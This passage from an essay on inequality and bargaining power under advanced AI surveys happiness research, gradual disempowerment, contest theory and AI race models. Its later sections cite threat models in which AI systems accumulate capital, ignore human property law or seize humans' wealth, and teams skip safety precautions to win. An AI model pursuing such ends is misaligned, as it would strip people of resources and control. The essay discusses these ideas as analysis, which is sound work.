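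Answers about hypothetical choices may not predict how people would feel. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2004) used a survey that asked the same Americans in 1987–88 and 1992–94 how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 7. He compared their answers with average earnings in their local area, typically home to about 150,000 people. In his simplest calculation, doubling a household's own income would raise happiness by 0.14 points, and doubling the local average would lower it by 0.14 (the coefficients on the logarithms of household and local income are 0.20 and −0.20).

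Rich areas might differ from poor ones in other ways, so Luttmer predicted local earnings from each area's mix of jobs and what those jobs paid in other states. The effect remained. It also remained when he followed the same people over time, though with weaker statistical support, and when he looked only at people who had not moved. When he combined the last two tests, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the effect remained.

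Comparison with richer neighbours seems to explain people's lower happiness better than local house prices do. Renters suffer from high prices and owners mostly gain from them, yet both groups were less happy when their neighbours earned more. The effect was stronger among people who socialised with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education. People in richer areas also worried more about money and argued about it more often with their partners. But Luttmer found no significant effect on his overall measure of depression or on self-reported health.

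His figures also don't show that only rank matters. After he corrected for errors in the survey's measure of income, the effect of a family's own income was about three times his main estimate. It was also larger than the effect of the neighbours' income, though that difference could have been due to chance. Those corrected estimates imply that people would be happier if everyone's income rose by the same percentage.

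Rich neighbours can also be good for people. *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2017) uses Gallup survey data to compare Americans' well-being with typical incomes in their postcode and wider metropolitan area. Well-being was higher among people whose postcode had higher incomes, but lower among those whose metropolitan area did. Rich people nearby may pay for better parks and schools, while rich people across the city mainly raise the cost of living and the standard people compare themselves with.

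The economist Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries didn't seem to become happier as they grew richer. He concluded that happiness depended on relative income. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied with their lives, and they saw no income at which the link disappeared. If they are right, growth improves lives, although with diminishing returns.

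Lotteries are a cleaner test of what money does, because chance decides who gets it. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Even that long afterwards, winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, partly because they were more satisfied with their finances, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The study can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of rank, because a prize makes the winner richer both in absolute terms and relative to the neighbours.

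### Why inequality might not make people unhappy

Living in a more unequal place has, on average, no effect on well-being or mental health, according to the largest test of the question. One might have expected an effect if people dislike earning less than others. The test was a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, and Nicolas Sommet and colleagues published it in *Nature* in late 2025. It covered 168 studies and more than 11 million people, according to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). Mowshowitz cites it in support of his view that inequality is not a problem in itself.

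A study can find no effect because it was too small to detect one, so Sommet's team also tested whether any effect was too small to matter, and concluded that it was. They tried 1,536 versions of the analysis and repeated it with Gallup data on up to 2 million people in over 150 countries. They also asked other researchers for unpublished results, because journals tend to reject studies that find no effect. *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* reached the same conclusion by following American counties and states over time.

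Earlier reviews found small harms. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes one review of 12 studies, which found a 19 per cent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations, and another of nine, which found a very weak link with mental illness in general. These reviews had far less evidence. Sommet's team also judged about 80 per cent of all research on the subject to be at high risk of bias.

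Their result is compatible with Luttmer's, because his calculation includes a person's own income and the local average, but not how widely incomes are spread around that average. Suppose three workers in one town earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and three in another earn $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. The average is $50,000 in both, so by Luttmer's figures the two workers on $50,000 should be equally happy. A study that adjusted for each person's own income would find that inequality had no effect, even if everyone in both towns cared about what the others earned. The same would be true if they cared about their rank, because every town has one richest person and one poorest, however large the gap between them.

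The two findings are harder to apply to AI, because a few enormous fortunes would raise average income as well as the spread. In the imagined country where one household takes 90 per cent of income, average income rises a hundredfold and ordinary incomes rise tenfold. On Luttmer's simplest figures, an ordinary household would gain 0.46 points from its own higher income. If it compared itself with the national average, it would also lose 0.92 points and end up less happy. If it compared itself with its neighbours, who are also ten times richer, it would lose 0.46 points and end up where it started. The result depends heavily on whom people compare themselves with, though these income changes are far larger than any in the data.

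There is some evidence that people judge their standing against neighbours, colleagues and family rather than the distant rich, as Connolly (2026) argues in *How Human Nature Can Both Sustain and Combat Economic Inequality*. In data from 71 countries, *Mind the gap* (2025) found that perceived inequality predicted people's well-being better than measured inequality did. A trillionaire whom nobody thinks about may therefore do little harm to people's mood, but one who is constantly in the news may do more.

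Sommet's team also found exceptions to the average. Inequality was associated with worse well-being when inflation was high, slightly better well-being when prices were stable, and poorer mental health in low-income populations. Sommet concludes that governments wanting to improve well-being should focus on lifting people out of poverty. That supports a generous floor more than equal shares. But no country in the data has had a Gini coefficient near 0.9, so the result may not hold at the levels of inequality that Trammell and Patel predict.

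### Other ladders, copies and envy

People can avoid losing one competition by entering another. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are most likely to keep their self-esteem in a society with many different standards of success and no agreement on which matters most. If 1,000 people all compete to be the richest, 990 of them will miss the top ten, but if they divide themselves evenly among 100 pursuits, such as chess, gardening and choral singing, everyone can be in the top ten at something. Luttmer's finding that people compare themselves mainly with others of similar education suggests that they already divide themselves up to some extent. With more free time, they could spread themselves across many more pursuits.

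This helps only with status. A champion gardener who wants a beach plot still has to outbid the richest household. It also helps less if everyone agrees that some pursuits matter more than others, since coming first in an activity nobody respects brings little esteem.

Substitutes can help with goods in fixed supply. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but thinks Hirsch's conclusions were needlessly gloomy. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected to the idea that growth only pushes up the prices of scarce positional goods. Tyssedal builds substitutes into the definition, because fixed supply hardly matters if people have a good alternative. A virtual beach that looked, sounded and felt real might satisfy someone who wanted the sea and the quiet.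 People can also create more of some scarce things over time, for example by restoring wild land.

Copies are worse substitutes when people value a good for being original or exclusive. Korinek observes that people can already copy the *Mona Lisa* almost perfectly and still care about the real one. Donald Hirsch points to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put its course materials online for free but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Students pay for both the teaching and a place that most applicants can't get.

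A third reply is that governments shouldn't act on envy even if it makes people unhappy. Luttmer describes the economist Martin Feldstein's argument that only poverty deserves attention, because a rise in the highest incomes is pure gain if it leaves nobody else with less money. Feldstein called people who object to such a rise "spiteful egalitarians". The alternative is to treat the discomfort as harm that one person's spending does to others, much like noise. A tax on consumption would then do less economic harm than standard calculations imply, because it would discourage spending that makes other people feel poorer.

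Feldstein's argument is persuasive when someone merely resents a neighbour's yacht, but envy doesn't explain every preference for equality. *Most people would sacrifice some life satisfaction* (Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga, 2026) reports that most people would accept a less satisfying life in exchange for a more equal society. Someone who only wanted to be better off than others would be unlikely to choose that. Some moral objections to inequality also don't depend on how anyone feels. And in the auction, the rise in the highest income hurt other people, because the nine families who used to rent the beach plots lost them, whether or not they envied the household that took their place.

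### What stays scarce

Given these replies, the desire for status is the least worrying case, because people can find other ways to earn respect, and neither growth nor redistribution can satisfy everyone's wish to come first.

Land and natural resources are a more serious problem, because people need some of them to live. If Korinek is right that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to other goods, a minimum income fixed in dollars could fail to cover them, even in a very rich world. Suppose a person receives $40,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in rent. If richer bidders push the rent up fourfold, to $60,000, the payment no longer covers it. A government could avoid this by linking the payment to the cost of housing or by providing homes directly. Full automation would also reduce the pressure on city rents, since people who no longer work don't need to live near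 jobs, and remote land is cheap.

A society can also decide not to auction its scarce goods. It can keep a beach open to everyone, hold a lottery for the plots, or give each person the same number of points to spend on them. Donald Hirsch suggests giving each London resident a yearly voucher for travel on the city's crowded roads. If people can sell their vouchers, everyone starts with an equal claim and those who prefer the money can have it, but poorer people will probably end up using the roads less. If they can't sell, access stays more equal, but some people are left with a voucher they would rather have sold. Song's model shows the same trade-off between points and markets, and which does better depends on how closely people's wealth matches what they want.

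Human time would also stay scarce. Korinek expects some people to keep preferring human therapists, carers and performers even if machines are better. The hours in a day are fixed, and someone with $500,000 a year has little need to work for anyone else, so the richest household would have to pay a great deal for a live orchestra. Time is one scarce good that people with no capital would still own.

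Lawsuits and elections are the hardest cases. Nobody can make a substitute for a court's verdict or a country's laws, and losers can't move to another competition, because the result binds them too. Making everyone richer doesn't help a side win if the other side's budget grows faster. AI might help if it gave both sides such good lawyers that extra money made no difference, and governments can limit campaign spending. But those limits are also laws, and the people who could outspend everyone else would gain the most from removing them.

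## Bargaining power when labour is no longer needed

People with small shares would rely on other laws besides limits on campaign spending. If machines did all the work, a household without capital would live on whatever the law or other people's generosity gave it. People who argue for ignoring shares assume that everyone will receive something. But employers and governments have shared past gains partly because they needed the recipients' cooperation, and several writers on AI expect that need to disappear.

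### What people could withhold

If a bakery adds $100 of value an hour and pays its bakers $60, a strike costs the bakers their wages and the owner $40 an hour, so the owner may prefer to offer a raise. Striking works only while the bakers are hard to replace. If an oven could run the whole bakery, a strike would cost the owner nothing.

Governments have depended on people in similar ways. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states came to serve their citizens largely because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A country that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and it can collect taxes more easily if most people pay willingly. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse orders.

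*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the origins of democracy and reports that war strengthened this leverage. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they gave recruits political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers wanted votes in return. Industry added to people's leverage by bringing workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes and protests. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* calls the result historically unusual and notes that researchers disagree about which of these changes caused democracy.

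### The vote as a lasting promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why rich rulers gave the vote to poor people who would then tax them. In their model, a revolution is possible only in some years. The elite can prevent one by paying the poor in those years, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The right to vote usually outlasts the unrest, and it lets the poor set the tax rate every year.

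Suppose the highest workable tax would give each poor person $1,000 a year, and people value a dollar next year at 95 cents today. A permanent payment is then worth $20,000. If the elite pays only when revolution threatens, and the chance of a threat in any future year is q, the promise is worth

$1,000 + q × $19,000.

Suppose a revolution would gain each poor person $10,000. At q = 10 per cent, the promise is worth $2,900, so the poor would reject it but accept the vote. At q = 80 per cent, the promise is worth $16,200, so the elite can keep power and pay them instead.

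A population that constantly threatens revolt may therefore get payments instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and introduced a welfare state, but became fully democratic only in 1919. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected their formal statement of when elites choose each option.

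The main evidence comes from Britain. The prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the 1867 reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The income Gini in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, partly because more workers had skills.

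Alternatively, the elite's values may have changed, or rival politicians may have wanted new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that both probably contributed, especially to votes for women. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with more armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But that is a weak test, since strikers and crowds can threaten a government without guns.

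Automation could weaken the fear of revolt, the need for soldiers and the need for educated workers, so which of these three explanations is right may not matter much for AI. Explanations based on values or political competition are more reassuring because they don't depend on people being useful.

### How two sides split a surplus

A standard rule in economics, from the mathematician John Nash, predicts how two sides will divide what they produce together. Each side gets what it would have if talks failed, plus half of what agreement adds. If owners and workers produce V together, and would have d₁ and d₂ respectively without a deal, the workers receive

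d₂ + ½ × (V − d₁ − d₂).

Suppose that, with little automation, the two sides produce 100 units together, while the owners alone could produce 20 and the workers alone 10. Agreement adds 70 units, so the workers receive 10 plus half of the 70, or 45. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Stage | Output together | Owners alone | Workers alone | Workers receive | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
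| Little automation | 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 45% |
| Partial automation | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Nearly full automation | 10,000 | 9,980 | 10 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Full automation | 10,010 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Full automation, 100 times richer | 1,000,010 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.001% |

Under partial automation, the workers' share collapses but their income rises. History so far looks more like this row than the later ones. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But once automation is nearly complete, the workers' help adds little and their income falls. Under full automation their help adds nothing, so they receive only what they could produce by themselves, and their share tends towards zero as the economy grows.

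Workers producing for themselves might not manage even those 10 units, because they would need land and energy that the owners' machines might need too. If the owners bought up the land, the workers would have less to fall back on.

The workers can get more than this if the owners are generous, or if the workers have rights that date from when they were still useful. Suppose an old law entitles them to 1 per cent of the 10,000 units that the owners produce, and courts enforce it even when talks fail. The workers then have 110 units without any deal, eleven times as much as before, but only for as long as somebody enforces the law.

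### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applied this kind of reasoning to democracy. If labour loses its value, elites have less reason to accept democracy. They also have more to fear from it, because people who can't earn a living may demand radical redistribution. Dictatorship was the usual form of government for most of history, and Garfinkel thinks the world is more likely than not to return to it eventually.

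In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument to companies. They argue that powerful organisations look after people who make them money or affect their hold on power. Technology firms give engineers free meals because good engineers are hard to find, and states fund schools because educated people pay more tax. If AI earned the money instead, these investments would bring no return. They named the problem after the "resource curse", in which many countries that live off oil or minerals neglect their citizens.

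They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments would depend much less on workers.

One common objection is that people will always want some jobs done by other people. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that parents without incomes couldn't pay for one, and the state would no longer profit from educating their children. Another objection is that companies need customers. But owners of AI companies could sell energy, land and robots to one another, and use the output for their own projects, such as settling Mars.

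Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rivals. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever and still hold elections. But politicians would rely on AI to advise them and write laws, and automated police could stop protests before they began. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy, because others would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

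They also argue that a basic income could weaken people's political position. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it paid their incomes instead, they would depend on it.

These arguments show that governments would have less reason to look after people, not that they would stop doing so. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. The forecasts also depend on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

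### Whether a little goodwill is enough

The very small tax that Mowshowitz has in mind would greatly raise the workers' income in the fully automated economy above. A tax of 1 per cent on the owners' 10,000 units would raise it from 10 to 110, just as the old law did.

Drago and Laine worry that competition would prevent even a basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its rivals. But a small payment would slow the country's growth only slightly. Suppose two countries earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. The first reinvests all its earnings, and the second reinvests 99 per cent and gives 1 per cent to its people. The second grows at 9.9 per cent a year, so after a century its economy is 9 per cent smaller than the first's. If it gave away 20 per cent of its earnings instead, its economy would be 84 per cent smaller. Competition is therefore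 a much stronger argument against large payments than against small ones.

Drago and Laine also cite historical research which found that large falls in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. That is a good reason to doubt that governments would equalise wealth. It is weaker evidence about whether they would provide a floor, because a floor costing 1 per cent of output would hardly change the distribution of wealth.

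More seriously, goodwill may not last, because the next owner might not care about other people at all. It may also not extend to people in other countries. Drago and Laine expect states to struggle to pay a basic income to foreigners, many of whom would have lost their work to the same machines.

Voters could keep the payments going if they still controlled the government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. It suggests concentrating payments on those who lose their jobs. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, likewise expects growth and capable democratic governments to soften the effects of rising inequality.

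Trammell and Patel think that if democracy lasted, full automation would make redistribution easier to justify, because nobody would need a reward for hard work and people already regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. If governments could stop investors from moving capital abroad, they might therefore tax it heavily without making personal rights easier to violate.

Voters may not demand a larger floor. *What is Work For?* (2026) points to evidence that many workers who lost out to technology have moved towards populist parties even where governments compensated them, although researchers have often assumed that such workers would support parties that promise redistribution. Money may not replace the status or purpose that people got from work, and politicians who offer those things could win without promising a larger floor.

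### What wealth buys in politics

The right to vote would protect the floor less well if rich people decided what governments did. In a 2014 study, political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with the opinions of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' opinions had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted.

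Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that the rich and the middle class wanted the same thing in about nine cases out of ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. Neither study shows what would happen under full automation, when the two groups might disagree much more about taxes on capital. "The rich" in these data are also the richest tenth of Americans, most of whom are far from being billionaires.

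AI companies and their investors already spend large sums on elections. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

Campaign spending doesn't guarantee an election win. Elon Musk and groups linked to him spent about $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in 2025, and their candidate lost by roughly ten percentage points. But rich people can also influence politics by buying news outlets or lobbying officials. The investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to argue that technology billionaires didn't turn their wealth into political power. He says he can no longer claim that, although he thinks most still don't.

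Future fortunes could fund far more spending than today's. In the imagined country where one household takes 90 per cent of income, 1 per cent of that household's yearly income would be $45 billion. To match it, each of the other households would have to give $45,000, or 9 per cent of its income. They would also have to agree on how to spend it, while the richest household could act alone.

### Power that does not come from work

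Trammell and Patel accept that workers would lose their economic leverage but argue that this need not end democracy. People can have power because others need them, or because they can penalise anyone who ignores them. Trammell and Patel compare the change to what happened to physical fitness, which was once a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people who wanted to stay fit had to go to the gym. A society could similarly create new ways for ordinary people to have a say, though the essay gives no detailed design.

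In the bargaining formula, if workers can impose losses on the owners, the owners have less when talks fail. Suppose the owners would lose 1,000 of their 10,000 units under full automation if there were a general refusal to cooperate with the authorities. The workers would then receive 510 units instead of 10, even though they produce almost nothing.

Jan Kulveit doubts that this leverage would last, and Mowshowitz finds his objection persuasive. As machines took over policing and defence, people would be less able to obstruct the state. A government that feared its population would also have reason to watch it more closely or restrict its freedom.

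*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more peaceful kind of leverage, in which the state would give each citizen a unique key to some of the country's computing power. Only that person could activate the computing power or lease it to others, so citizens could withhold it much as workers withhold labour. If the owners' output fell from 10,000 units to 7,000 without the citizens' computing power, the formula would give the citizens about 1,510. Unlike a yearly payment, the keys would give people something the owners need. But they would work only if the state couldn't cancel them or build enough new computers to replace the computing power they control.

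Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful, by developing AI that helps workers instead of replacing them and by giving everyone control of their own AI. Trammell and Patel think the need for labour can't be preserved permanently. If machines that can replace people are possible and wages keep rising, building those machines becomes more profitable every year. The attempt could still delay the replacement of workers, who would have the leverage to secure other rights in the meantime.

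### Whether people would own the wealth at all

All these proposals assume that people, or governments they control, would still own the machines. Mowshowitz doubts this, which is why he considers distribution among humans the less urgent question. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees no reason for superintelligent machines to respect human property law. Yudkowsky compares relying on that law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, another critic of Trammell and Patel, adds that property rights have often not survived much smaller upheavals.

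People could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly all the capital if they were allowed to own property. He thinks barring them from owning it would make it hard for them to do business. Kulveit argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know sooner than people which kinds were valuable. A person who held a broad mix of today's shares could therefore miss most of the growth.

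Once AI systems held most of the wealth, they might also agree to respect one another's property but seize that of humans. Mowshowitz notes that groups with a lot of wealth but little power have often lost their wealth this way.

Trammell and Patel predict only what would happen to inequality if capital did all the work and people still owned it. They do not claim to cover every effect of advanced AI. Mowshowitz accepts their reasoning but not their assumptions. If he is right, how people divide wealth would matter much less, but only because they would have little left to divide. That does not support the claim that abundance makes small shares harmless.

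Inequality may also threaten the survival of property rights. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay objected that he treats the two as separate problems, although people with no stake in a system have little reason to defend it. On that view, a very unequal distribution would make it harder for anyone, including the richest, to keep what they own.

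## Whether a larger prize makes rivals cooperate or fight

A larger surplus could give rivals a reason to stop fighting over it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if decision-makers foresaw how much a well-managed transition to advanced AI could yield, they might care much more about managing it well and much less about getting a slightly larger share. It gives the example of the United States and China, which might otherwise sabotage each other. Each could end up with more by accepting a smaller share of a surplus that sabotage has not destroyed.

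Suppose two rival countries have a 40 per cent chance of ruining the surplus if they race, and otherwise each is equally likely to take all of it. Each can then expect 30 per cent of the total. If they cooperate, each gets 40 per cent, other countries get the rest, and the risk of ruin is 5 per cent, so each can expect 38 per cent. Cooperation is better whatever the size of the surplus, because these percentages don't depend on it.

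The size of the surplus matters more if returns to wealth diminish. Suppose a fight leaves the loser with one unit and the winner with everything else. The table gives the smallest share that a side with an even chance of winning should accept instead of fighting. The share depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses value to its holder.

| Values | Total of 100 units | Total of 10,000 units |
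|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| γ = 1 | 10% | 1% |
| γ = 0.5 | 30% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% |

If γ is 1 or more, growth makes many more deals acceptable to both sides. If both sides have linear values, an even split is the only deal both will accept, unless fighting causes losses.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites research suggesting that rising incomes make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety. But that research covers countries that grew rich over decades, few of which could have expected to capture nearly all the gains.

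### How much rivals spend on winning

Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies spending on fights over a prize, gives a less hopeful answer. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard model, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. As in the example of the lawsuit, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, together they spend

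V × (n − 1)/n.

Two companies competing for $100 billion would therefore spend $25 billion each. If one of them spent another $1 billion, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to just under 51 per cent, which is worth slightly less than $1 billion. If the prize were $10 trillion, each would spend $2.5 trillion. In both cases their combined spending equals half the prize, and each would be twice as well off if they had agreed to spend nothing.

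A larger prize can also attract more rivals. Each of the two companies competing for $100 billion expects a net gain of $25 billion. If a company can earn the same elsewhere, no third company has a reason to join. But if the prize grows to $10 trillion and earnings elsewhere stay the same, companies will join until there are twenty, and together they will spend the equivalent of 95 per cent of the prize on competing for it.

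Total effort differs in other kinds of contest. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, rivals spend a growing fraction of the prize as it gets larger. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests in which a side must win several rounds, somewhat as AI companies compete with one model after another. It proves that total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, though that limit approaches the whole prize as the number of rounds needed to win increases.

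The standard model may exaggerate the waste. Lobbyists usually spend far less than the value of the laws they want, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. Corchón distinguishes contests that only move wealth around from those that produce something useful, such as research. Much of what AI companies spend to beat one another also pays for better AI, so not all of that money is wasted.

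### Dividing the prize or taking all of it

Diminishing returns are one explanation for the Tullock paradox. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) considers rivals who divide a prize in proportion to their spending, as regions might divide public funds. As the prize grows, a little more of it is worth less to each rival, so their spending is a smaller fraction of the prize.

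The table's second column applies their formula to two equal rivals as the prize grows from 100 units to 10,000. The third column does the same for a contest in which the loser gets one unit and the winner gets the rest.

| Values | Change in spending if rivals divide the prize | Change in spending if the winner takes nearly all |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | falls to a hundredth | almost none |
| γ = 1 | none | doubles |
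| γ = 0.5 | 10 times more | 11 times more |
| Linear | 100 times more | about 100 times more |

When the winner takes nearly everything, growth never makes the rivals spend noticeably less on competing. Each is trying to avoid ending up with almost nothing, rather than to gain a slightly larger share, which would matter less as they got richer. If the loser would also live under the winner's control, each side has a further reason to spend, and that reason doesn't weaken with wealth.

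The calming effect of diminishing returns also depends on whether rivals can pay out of their winnings. Dickson and colleagues assume that a dollar spent hurts just as much when the prize is large. That fits, for example, lost lives or money that a rival has to find long before any prize arrives. But if two rivals dividing a prize could pay out of their winnings, each would try to have as much money left as possible and would again spend a quarter of the prize, whatever its γ. Companies that raise money by selling investors a claim on future profits are close to this position.

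### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Fighting wastes resources, so some division of the prize must leave both sides better off than a fight would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states nevertheless go to war. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight for it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any deal that gives each more than $30.

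If the cost of fighting stays the same, this range shrinks as a share of the prize when the prize grows. With $10,000 at stake, each side would insist on at least $4,980. A deal would still be possible, but a little overconfidence could prevent it. The two sides can agree on how to split $100 even if each thinks it has a 69 per cent chance of winning, but they can't agree on how to split $10,000 if each thinks its chance is even 51 per cent. The range would not shrink as a share of the prize if the cost of war grew as fast as the prize, for instance because a war would destroy the data centres that both sides wanted.

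Rational leaders can disagree about their chances of winning a war because each side has military secrets and reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how they planned to win. AI could make such mistakes more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's theory to AI, points out that satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but not what its AI can do.

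The second cause of war in Fearon's theory remains even if both sides have full information. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to share later, because it will have no reason to keep the promise. Its rival may attack while it still has a chance. Even if the rival doesn't expect an invasion, it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other side was stronger.

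Suppose two states dispute resources worth $1 trillion a year, and each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. All income from this year onward is then worth $10 trillion today. The states are equally strong now, but next year one of them will have AI that makes it unbeatable.

If the weaker state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything. That chance is worth $5 trillion on average, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, it can be sure of only this year's $1 trillion, since the stronger state can take everything afterwards. It therefore does better by fighting unless the war would cost it more than $4 trillion. Both states would prefer to split the income evenly forever, but nobody could enforce that agreement.

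If the resources were worth a hundred times as much, the weaker state would fight unless the war cost it more than $400 trillion. A larger prize therefore makes war more tempting unless returns diminish or the cost of war rises too. A credible promise of a large enough share of later income would prevent war. In the original example, if war would cost the weaker state $2 trillion, a guaranteed 23 per cent of all later income would be enough.

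The speed of the change also matters. If the stronger state's chance of winning rose only from 50 to 55 per cent, it could prevent an attack by giving up this year's income. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war, including the fear of a surprise attack. Explosive growth could produce such a shift if one country achieved it first.

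Fearon doesn't think fear of a rising rival is usually enough to cause a war. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and ran a serious risk of war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The essay on AI and war is more pessimistic. It gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all others. With that advantage, the country could break any treaty without fear of punishment.

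Two companies are in a somewhat better position than two states, because courts can enforce a contract between them. But this helps only as long as the winner has to obey the courts.

### Making a promise to share believable

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends reaching an agreement before anyone knows who will win. Until then, each country has reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a chance of winning everything. Once a country has won, it no longer has that reason to share, so the agreement needs a way to bind the winner.

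In one solution Fearon describes, the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do this by letting rivals make matching gains in territory. With AI, a leading country could share computer chips or access to the best models, so that no country could take everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes that democratic countries host data centres and chip production between them. But a country that already expects to win has much less reason to agree to share.

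The essay on AI and war suggests two other ways to make promises believable. Better lie detectors could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and developers could build AI that refused to help its own country overpower others. Lie detectors would not help if leaders promised sincerely and later changed their minds. The AI would help only if other countries could check it and its owners could not retrain it.

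### Racing at the expense of safety

Rivals can destroy a surplus without going to war if they take too many risks to reach it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skipping safety precautions. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

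A simple version shows how this works. Each team chooses s, the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's score is its skill, which luck sets somewhere between 0 and 1, minus s, and the highest score wins. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team is equally happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team's best choice is

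s = 1/(n × e),

up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies would each accept an even chance of disaster. Five would each accept an 80 per cent chance. If enmity fell to 0.4, two teams would take every precaution, and five would accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect enmity. If the winner shares a vast surplus and returns diminish quickly, a small share may be worth nearly as much to the losers as winning would have been. Enmity then falls towards zero, and no team loses much by being careful. This is the strongest argument that abundance leads to cooperation, but it works only if the teams believe that the winner will share.

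*Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger grows when teams know more about one another. In the simple version with two bitter enemies, the average chance of a safe outcome falls from 50 to 33 per cent when each can see the other's skill. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, because the other team will drop all precautions to catch up. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though it could also prevent a war that starts from a misjudgement.

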